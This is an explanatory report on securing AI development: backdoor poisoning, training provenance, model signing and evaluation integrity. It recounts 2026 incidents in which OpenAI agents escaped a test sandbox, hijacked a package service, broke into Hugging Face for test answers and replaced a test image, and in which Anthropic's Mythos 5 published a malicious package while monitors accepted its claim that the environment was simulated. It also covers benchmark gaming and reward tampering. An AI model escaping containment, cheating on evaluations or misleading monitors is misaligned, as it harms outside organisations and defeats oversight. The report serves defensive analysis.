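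Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related result for attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. If a model learns to recognise triggers from these labels, the training procedure has in effect learned the attacker's secret rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant in this way. As the proof predicts, Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but could not be learned by the defender.

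However, defenders rarely have labelled examples of triggers. They might obtain some after an attack or by finding the poisoned data, but by then they already know something is wrong. Kaneko also proves only that a defender could reconstruct the rule, not that they could notice a backdoor exists. The proof does not apply to someone who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers, so developers have a reason to guard access to the training job even more closely than access to the data.

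### Proving how a model was made

If inspecting a finished model is unreliable, a developer could instead try to prove which code and data produced it. Signing the finished file would not show this, so the developer would have to record the code, data, settings and random numbers for each job, and save regular checkpoints. The developer would then publish or securely store a hash of each item so that any later replacement could be detected.

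A checker could then rerun parts of the training, starting each time from a saved checkpoint and using the recorded data and code, to see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If a run is divided into 100 equal segments and somebody tampered with five of them, a checker who reruns ten at random has about a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If the tampering affected only one segment, the chance falls to 10 percent. Rerunning ten segments costs about a tenth as much as the original run, or nearly $8 million for GPT-4.

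Storage is expensive as well. A thousand checkpoints of a 1-terabyte model take up a petabyte, and resuming training requires additional data that can be larger than the weights. The checker also has to tolerate small rounding differences. If the tolerance is too strict, honest runs fail, and if it is too loose, a small change may pass.

Cryptography offers a way to avoid the rerun. The company that trains the model would produce a mathematical proof that it had followed the agreed procedure, which the client could easily check. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Such proofs are already too slow for checking a model's individual answers, which take far less computation than training.

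The proof must also cover the random numbers, because an attacker may have tampered only with those. The client could supply them, the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. A more serious problem is that when the client is paying for expertise as well as computing power, the trainer may choose the method, leaving the client with no agreed procedure to check the work against. A frontier developer has a similar problem with its own staff, who may have good reasons to change the settings partway through a long run.

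Even a perfect proof shows only that certain inputs produced certain weights. If the ByteDance intern changed the code as alleged, an accurate record would have identified the altered version and when it first ran. But the harmful fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues studied would all have passed, because the service correctly trained each model on the data the customer supplied. Catching such jobs still requires someone to review the data.

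These methods are most practical for fine-tuning, where a job may be short enough to repeat. A second team could rerun the job on separate machines with the approved code and data, then compare the two models' word probabilities, as Bulut did with old and new versions. A large difference would suggest that the original job had not run as approved. Checking a job this way would roughly double its cost, so the developer would probably use the method only for models it was about to release.

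## A compromised test environment: OpenAI's incident of July 2026

Developers use test results to help decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add, so someone who falsifies the results can do harm without touching the weights, the data or the training code. If a dangerous model scores too low on a hacking test, the developer may release it with filters meant for a weaker model. A score that is too high on that test is less dangerous because it leads to unnecessary caution, but on a test of whether a model behaves safely, a score that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low.

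The test environment is also a risk. Developers switch off many safeguards during cybersecurity tests to measure the model's full capabilities. A test environment may therefore hold a company's most capable model in its least restricted form, before anyone knows what it can do.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for test answers. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked both groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI missed warnings before that period and linked the intrusion to its own tests after it, so the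 public account of both comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The test machines had no direct internet connection. Models sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let the machines use an internal package service that fetched packages from the public registries. Anyone who controlled the service could use its outside connection. Many research jobs also logged in to it with the same credential, which goes against least privilege and usually makes it harder to tell which job did what.

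In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, along with signs of unintended communication between agents. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The activity was aimed at OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not part of the test. The advice is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

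The package service failed late on 4 July under load from the agents. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new jobs. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

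OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but machines running untrusted code still depended on a service with a path to the outside. That dependence had made the flaw dangerous. A longer pause might have given someone time to connect the damaged service with what the other team had seen in May.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a new alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff back to the tests. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

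Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets, and no problems when it checked its published software. These checks matter because many other developers download models from the site.

### The replaced test image

During the incident, agents replaced a trusted test image in the store that OpenAI's test machines drew on. A test image is a packaged copy of the environment in which a test runs. If a machine had fetched the replacement, the agents could have completed their task without solving it, which would have falsified the test results. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any job had fetched or run the image.

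This resembles the package compromises at suppliers in the spring, except that the altered file was in a store inside the company. Test machines that accepted only signed images would probably have rejected it. Without that check, a replaced image could affect more than one score, because the developer may use the same image to test many models.

OpenAI's own scoring also had a weakness. Most of the agents involved had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read that the public version of the test also checks whether a model used the intended flaw. OpenAI's internal version did not check this and would have scored a stolen answer the same as an honest one, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' results.

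### What OpenAI changed

Most of the remedies are things that a security team at a bank would recognise.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No shared login for research jobs | Many jobs held the same access | Standard |
| Outgoing traffic only to approved destinations, with two separate layers of network control | The package service offered a way out | Standard |
| Virtual machines for untrusted code | The old sandboxes did not contain the agents | Standard |
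| More sensors, and decoys that raise an alarm when touched | OpenAI recognised the escape late | Standard |
| Clear authority to stop and restart work | The run continued after 27 June and tests resumed on 7 July | Standard |
| Automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions | Nobody was running such monitors on these tests | Specific to AI |
| A tool that halts all runs of a given test or type of agent | Responders had many separate runs to stop | Mostly specific to AI |
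| Training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible | Agents kept looking for other ways to succeed | Specific to AI |
| Restricted storage for the weights of the models involved | Anyone who ran the model again could repeat the problem | Specific to AI |

OpenAI emphasises that the agents used previously unknown flaws, which no developer can patch in advance. This is a fair defence of the package service's software, but not of the shared login, the advice on 27 June or the quick restart. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever".

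It also calls for several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker must defeat all of them. Independence is the difficult part. For example, a network rule and a sandbox are not independent if both allow traffic to the same package service, because an attacker who takes over that service defeats both. OpenAI eventually removed the service from this research environment.

The most useful new rule gives responders 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the run continued by default. The rule will last only if false alarms are rare, because researchers whose work stops every day will press for exceptions.

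OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and they will not have that advantage in the next one.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. It reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint from the family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A developer can only be sure it has switched off a model if it can list every running copy.

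The response also slowed OpenAI's work. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening its infrastructure even though this would slow research. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The company now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an attack.

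### Anthropic's unsealed tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had reached had noticed the incidents at the time.

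An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines with a working internet connection, so these models did not have to break out of anything. Claude was told in its prompts that there was no connection. Checking the connection before each run would probably have prevented all three incidents. It would not have stopped OpenAI's models, whose machines had no direct connection.

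In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had often written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as the explanation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said in a new assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Researchers gathered the new evidence by restarting Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the information it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a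 malicious package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The July search had also missed an incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant runs overlooked a set of them. Anthropic found this fourth case, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases again is a reasonable check on the method, but the search could still have missed types of incident that both the filter and Claude tend to overlook.

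OpenAI is relying heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and Anthropic's tests give a specific reason to worry about this. Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, and the ones that read reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI's monitors should give more weight to what a model does than to the reasons it gives.

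Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

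Anthropic now asks outside testers of its less restricted models to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs. They must also monitor evaluations live and confirm that each task can be solved. OpenAI's experience supports the last requirement. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

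Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection. If the model is told it has no access and that turns out to be false, it has to work out what the mistake means.

Both companies brought in METR, on different terms. Anthropic's agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against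 users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

### The dispute over Llama 4

People can distort test results more easily than models can, and without breaking into anything. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it promoted a second-place ranking on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which differed from the version the public could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The fall in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference in quality, since neighbouring models often have very close scores.

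Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. But readers had no indication that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies, according to a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). In those comparisons, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

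Critics also made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions from other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He said the results were uneven because other companies were still adjusting their services' software to the new models.

The argument resumed when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts this remark with Meta's original denial, though the two statements do not really conflict. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That supports the complaint about substituted models, which Meta had more or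 less conceded, but not the claim about training on test questions. LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have had direct knowledge. The accusation has lasted anyway, and Fortune (2026) brought it up again in July when Meta released another model.

Selective reporting can inflate a score even if every test is honest. LMArena allowed a few companies to test models privately and publish only the results they liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 models there in the month before Llama 4's release. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good models, and chance moves each measured score around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the 27 will score about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high.

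Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and their proposals can be judged without trusting them. They want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private entries, and to limit how many models each company can test at once, perhaps to three.

A company that submits one version of a model to a safety test and releases another would make the result worthless, just as it would with a popularity ranking. The tester can guard against this by recording a hash of the weights it tested, so that anyone with access to the released weights can check that they match. The record should also include the system prompt and any filters, since these can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

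### Protecting a score

One protection is for the harness to send the model's answers to a separate machine for scoring, which neither the model nor the team that built the model can write to. Anthropic found some evidence that this is necessary when it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable scoring. In simulations, the model was then willing to tamper with its own reward. A separate machine does not help if the grader checks the wrong thing, as OpenAI's internal version of ExploitGym did when it ignored how an agent had found its answer. A good grader would also examine the record of what the model did, or at least a sample of it.

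Testers can make cheating harder by keeping the answers off public websites and off the machines where the model works, but the place where the answers are stored then becomes a target, as happened at Hugging Face. If a test asks a model to retrieve a secret, the harness can generate a new one for each run, so that a copy from elsewhere is useless. Tests of knowledge need private questions, which testers have to replace once they leak.

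Keeping test questions secret offers less protection if the developer has many similar ones, because training on those can raise a model's score without a leak of the test itself. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Independent reruns are the strongest check, and LMArena's retest of Maverick showed how much they can reveal. The second team should use the same weights and its own copy of the harness. The two scores will normally differ somewhat by chance. On a test with 898 tasks and a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 898), or about 1.7 percentage points, if the tasks are independent. Two such runs would differ by more than about 4.6 points only one time in 20.

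A larger gap is a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised its index score for Scout, another Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43 after the company began accepting answers in a slightly different format. Neither score involved dishonesty. Two teams therefore have to agree on the scoring rules before they can learn anything from a difference in their scores.

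Tasks that no model has ever solved could help testers detect leaked answers, since a sudden series of successes would suggest a leak. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice to use only solvable tasks, because models that face impossible ones are more likely to look for a way around them. As a compromise, testers could include a few never-solved tasks in tests that give the model no tools, where it can do little except answer wrongly.

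Outside testing also adds risk, because every independent evaluator needs access to an unreleased model, often without its safeguards, and so becomes another insider. Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that a partner had built. This risk is a reason to hold evaluators to the developer's own security standards, but not a good reason to leave all testing to developers.

### Treating agents as insiders

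Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue for treating AI agents as insiders. They point out that some models have access to classified US government networks, and that in tests models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and misled the people overseeing them. They add that an agent may pose a greater risk than an employee, because existing insider-risk programmes monitor employees but mostly do not cover agents.

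They recommend that organisations test each model under the conditions in which it will work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions promptly. They also want rules that specify which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and who then withdraws that access.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen this argument, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations while taking tests. OpenAI's agents began with a login the company had given them, as an insider would. A rule disqualifying any agent that attacked the company's own infrastructure would have ended the run on 27 June.

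AI agents differ from employees in several ways, though, and some of these differences favour the defender. A developer can rerun a model through the same situation with one fact changed and see what it does, which an investigator cannot do with an employee. Anthropic did this many times with Mythos 5. It also examined the model's internal activity, though that evidence was weak. A developer can also monitor an agent fully without silencing whistleblowers, and can lock away its weights.

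Agents are also harder to manage than employees in other ways. An employee acts alone or with a few accomplices, while a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults. Two-party authorisation depends on the second party judging independently, but another copy of the same model may accept the same bad argument, much as Anthropic's monitor accepted one from Mythos 5. Threats of dismissal or prosecution, which deter at least some employees, have no obvious equivalent for a model. An agent can also do in a weekend what might take a human intruder weeks, so a monthly review of access logs would come too late.

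Vetting a model also differs from vetting a person, because a background check relies on past conduct and a new model has none. Developers have to rely on tests instead, but Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may not predict what they would do to a real system.

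An insider programme also has to account for the insider's job. An accountant who scans the company network is behaving suspiciously, but a model taking a hacking test has been told to attack something. Distinguishing the assigned attack from an unauthorised one requires a written record of which systems the model may touch. Anthropic's prompts did not specify these systems in any of the four incidents.

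In both cases, the suspect's own account is unreliable evidence. Anthropic at first relied on what Claude had written about its situation, much as Google's investigator had accepted Linwei Ding's signed statement.

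## Which ordinary software controls carry over to AI development

Most of OpenAI's fixes after its July 2026 incident were standard security measures. Two years earlier, Google engineers Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues had argued in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) that AI developers should extend the controls they already use for software and need not reinvent them. Gekker and colleagues are more doubtful, and write that AI brings threats that older security practices alone cannot fully address.

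Controls that restrict accounts, machines and software packages need little change for AI development, but those that depend on reading the finished product, or on rebuilding it and comparing the results, work badly for a model.

| Control | Does it carry over? | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Unchanged | Many OpenAI research jobs shared one login to the package service that agents took over |
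| Two-party authorisation | Unchanged for people, needs adapting for AI agents | Somebody got round xAI's review rule and changed Grok's prompt |
| Logging | Needs adapting | OpenAI's monitoring flagged an attack, but staff let the hacking test continue |
| Dependency pinning | Unchanged for packages, needs adapting for data | LiteLLM had not pinned the version of its security scanner |
| Sandboxing | Needs adapting | OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment |
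| Signing | Needs adapting to large models | Agents replaced a trusted test image in OpenAI's store |
| Provenance records | Needs adapting | Malicious TanStack packages carried valid records |
| Code review | Unchanged for code, no working equivalent for weights | ByteDance's intern allegedly altered training code, which a colleague could have read |
| Reproducible builds | No working equivalent for large training runs | Rerunning ByteDance's project would probably have given different weights even without sabotage |

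### Accounts, packages and machines

Least privilege and dependency pinning carry over most easily, because AI developers use the same kinds of accounts and packages as other software developers. Pinning is harder to apply to data, because checking web images against recorded hashes also discards many images that changed for harmless reasons.

Google has described an unusually strict form of two-party authorisation, which it introduced to guard against insiders. Its cluster manager, Borg, runs a program in production only if several people have approved the code and an approved build system produced it. The scheme also stops one person from changing the configuration of a running service alone. A rule like this would probably have blocked both the change to Grok's prompt and the tampering that ByteDance alleges, if one person acted alone in each case.

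Two-person approval also requires a second person who can judge the request. An engineer can read ten changed lines of code, but not ten million new training examples. If one copy of an AI model makes the request and another copy reviews it, the reviewer may repeat the first copy's mistake.

Sandboxing needs more work because an AI agent, unlike ordinary software written in advance, can study its surroundings and try something else to get out. Chaudhuri and colleagues say training is also hard to sandbox because it relies on specialised chips and often runs across several systems.

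Developers can log events as they do for other software, but they also need to record which data and code each training job read so that they can investigate a suspect model. Logs of AI agents are too long for people to read, so Anthropic used Claude to review them after its own incidents.

### How model signing works

Software companies have signed their programs for decades. A model needs a slightly different method because it consists of several files, some of them enormous. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the main standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The process has four steps:

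1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so that the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature against the signer's public key or certificate, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If any file fails to match, it rejects the model.

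One signature covers all of a model's files because separately signed files could be mismatched, for instance if someone paired new weights with an old configuration. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends hashing the files of a large model individually so that many processors can share the work and a user who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

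The signer can use an ordinary long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models. The standard's developers prefer Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's account. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, so an insider who misused the account would leave a trace they could not quietly delete. An AI developer can run a private version of the service to keep an unreleased model's existence secret.

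Signing lets users verify who published a model, which matters on sites where anyone can upload one. Researchers have altered a popular model to spread misinformation and published it under a name that looked legitimate. A signature would have shown users who checked it that the model did not come from the original developer.

### Who signs models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 and the formal specification in June. Version 1.1 followed in October, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists a small update, 1.1.1. Together, these releases added support for hardware security keys, private Sigstore services and a faster hashing method. As of July 2026, version 1.2 was due soon and version 2 was in development.

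Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has built a system that automatically signs models under the uploader's identity, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. Cohere and IBM have also adopted the standard, though IBM calls its signatures experimental and warns that the feature may change.

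All these signatures protect models on their way to outside users. There is much less public evidence that developers sign checkpoints internally, where an insider would tamper with them. Google said in 2024 that it was introducing signed provenance records for its own models, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights undetected.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signature would also cover any change someone made between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI paper therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

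Long training runs may need signatures on the checkpoints saved during training. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, project leader Mihai Maruseac mentions, without naming a company, interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, so that training restarted from bad weights. Google's signing library could already sign every checkpoint in 2024, which would reveal such tampering, but the option was off by default because the files are so large that signing them can delay training.

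A signature also does nothing unless someone verifies it. Hugging Face had offered an older way to sign uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few people used it, probably because managing the keys was a chore. Maruseac would like libraries such as PyTorch to refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification, which would protect people who never check, but this had not happened as of July 2026.

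The sources on model signing are not fully independent of one another. Maruseac, who now works on security at OpenAI, co-wrote Google's paper and the introduction to the specification, and helped edit the coalition's paper. This overlap is a reason to want outside figures on how many users verify what they download, but not to doubt that signing works, since it uses well-understood cryptography.

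### A poisoned checkpoint with a valid signature

Suppose a developer approves a dataset for fine-tuning and records its hash, *A*. An engineer with write access then replaces some of the examples with poisoned ones, which changes the hash to *B*. The training job runs the approved code on the altered data and saves a checkpoint of four files, which contain a backdoor. The training system hashes the four files and signs a manifest of the hashes.

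At deployment, a server recomputes the four hashes. They all match and the signature is valid, so the model loads. These checks prove that the training system signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since, which rules out a swap in storage or by the cloud company. But the tampering took place before the signing, and a file that was already poisoned when it was signed still passes the checks.

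A provenance record for the job would list the version of the code, the model it started from and the dataset with hash *B*. The developer could set a rule that servers load a model only if all the inputs in its record are approved. Since the approved dataset has hash *A*, the server would reject the checkpoint even if nobody had found the backdoor.

This works only if the alteration came after approval and the record is honest.

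| What happened | Does the signature verify? | Does the provenance check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the checkpoint after signing | No | Not needed |
| Someone altered the data after approval | Yes | Yes, because the dataset's hash is not on the approved list |
| A contractor supplied poisoned data before approval | Yes | No, because the approved hash already includes the poison |
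| Someone altered the data and forged the record | Yes | No, unless the forger could not reach the key that signs records |

The record still helps in the contractor's case, but only once the developer learns that a dataset was poisoned. The developer can then search its records for all models trained on that data and withdraw them. OpenSSF's GUAC tool can run this kind of search. Without records, the developer would have to reconstruct the list of models from old logs and people's memories.

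### A graded standard for provenance

Whether anyone can forge the record depends on the system that writes it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades such systems. Google published it in 2021, based on its internal rules, and OpenSSF now maintains it. The current version is 1.2.

SLSA defines a build as a process that turns input files into output files. Chaudhuri and colleagues apply this definition to AI by treating a training run as the build. Its inputs are the training code, the datasets, the training library and any earlier model, and its output is a checkpoint. On this reading, the three build levels would require the following of a training run.

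| Level | Requirement for software | Meaning for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | A file lists the code, data and starting model, but an insider could easily forge it |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | The training platform signs the record, not the researcher who started the job |
| 3 | The platform keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from them | Other jobs cannot interfere with this one, and the training code cannot reach the key |

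Preparing a dataset can be treated as a build too. Each time someone filters, relabels or merges data, the result is recorded as a new dataset with a link to the original. A developer can then trace a model back through every version of its data. In practice, people often clean or extend a dataset without changing its version number, so the same name can refer to different contents.

Developers also have to decide how much detail to record. A single hash for the whole dataset takes little storage or effort and shows whether anything changed. A structure that covers each example separately would also show whether a particular document was in the training data, but it takes more storage and effort. Google had not settled this question in 2024.

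Level 3 is particularly difficult for training. Researchers often train models in a series of improvised steps, and some libraries let them add data or code to a job that is already running. A record made at the start would miss these additions. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider having data-loading libraries record every input, reconstructing the inputs from storage logs, or running jobs in a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list. The sandbox gives the best record but requires every team to use it.

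An OpenSSF group is studying how to apply SLSA to models, whose development chains tend to be longer than those of ordinary software. Its work builds on Atlas, an Intel project that records each stage from preparing the data to using the model. A tool from the project can already produce SLSA records, according to Docs.rs' *atlas-cli 0.2.0*. The number of records is becoming a problem, because a model that goes through many steps could end up with more record files than weight files. Version 2 of the signing format is meant to combine the records, though Maruseac notes that in one proposed design somebody could simply delete a line.

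Another gap in SLSA is that its build levels require a platform to list a build's dependencies only on a best-effort basis. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model's dependencies include its training data, the input an attacker would most want to hide. A developer relying on SLSA to track training data would have to add its own rule that the list must be complete.

### Valid records for malicious packages

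In the TanStack attack of May 2026, the attackers took a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to sign malicious packages through Sigstore, so the packages had genuine provenance records. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, concluded that provenance identifies the pipeline that made a package but does not show that the pipeline behaved properly.

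Several reports said that these records met Level 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes this, because the build platform did not isolate its builds as Level 3 requires. The correction is fair, since the attack used a cache that one build could poison for another and a token that a build step could read, and Level 3 is meant to prevent both weaknesses. But a user who checked only the signatures could not have known that the builds were not isolated. Somebody has to inspect the platform itself, and for a frontier developer's training cluster that would usually be the developer.

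A better build platform would not solve the insider problem either. SLSA does not cover producers who deliberately make malicious software. If an insider gets a harmful change approved, a Level 3 platform will still build it and sign an accurate record of the build. Version 1.2 partly addresses this with separate levels for source code, which cover change history and the enforcement of rules such as two-person review. These source controls are closer to what ByteDance would have needed.

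### Why nobody can review a model

Code review works as well on training code as on any other code. It fails for the weights because they contain no instructions for a reviewer to read. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare models with compiled programs, which are also hard to read directly. However, an expert can take a compiled program apart and work out what it does, whereas testers can observe a model's behaviour on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

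Pretraining datasets are too large for people to review in full. Someone reading FineWeb's English text at 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 95,000 years to finish. Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read at least a sample, but poisoned examples can look harmless, as they did in the Phantom Transfer experiment.

Developers have partial substitutes. They can review the programs that select and filter the training data, which are ordinary code, and they can audit the finished model for hidden behaviour. A clean audit shows only that those particular tests found nothing, whereas reading a short program can sometimes rule out hidden behaviour.

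### Why nobody can rebuild one

A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce bit-for-bit identical output. Two independent teams can then build the same program and compare hashes. An attacker would have to compromise both teams' systems to tamper with the build unnoticed.

Comparing hashes from independent rebuilds does not work for large training runs, because rounding differences usually give two untampered runs different weights and therefore different hashes. Even if a developer forced the results to match, it would have to pay for the whole run twice. The team repeating the run would also need the secret code and data, which would create another group of insiders. SLSA does not require independent rebuilds even for ordinary software, partly because owners of closed source code may be unwilling to share it.

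An exact repeat of a training run would reproduce any backdoor that came from the training data, so matching hashes of the weights would not show that the data was clean.

Reproducible builds are more promising for the steps before training than for training itself. Removing duplicates and applying fixed filters are ordinary computations, so a second team could repeat them on the same raw data and compare the results bit for bit. This would catch an insider who added documents after filtering. The comparison is harder if a language model does the filtering, because its answers may vary slightly between runs. Developers can also rerun short fine-tuning jobs or parts of long training runs, but they have to accept a close match rather than an identical one.

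### What governments recommend

Official guidance mostly starts with familiar measures and extends them to data and weights. The NSA guidance of May 2025, published jointly with the US agencies CISA and the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), among others, covers data in the most detail. It recommends storing training data in a signed database that people can add to but cannot change without being detected. Developers should check the database's certificate at the start of each training run, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the database. This check would have stopped the poisoned fine-tuning job in the example above before it used any computing time.

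For data from the open web, the agencies suggest trusting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. This would make attacks harder but would also discard most original writing, which appears in one place. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check web data properly to avoid using it until better safeguards exist. They also want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, though this would not cover compromised data that nobody has found yet.

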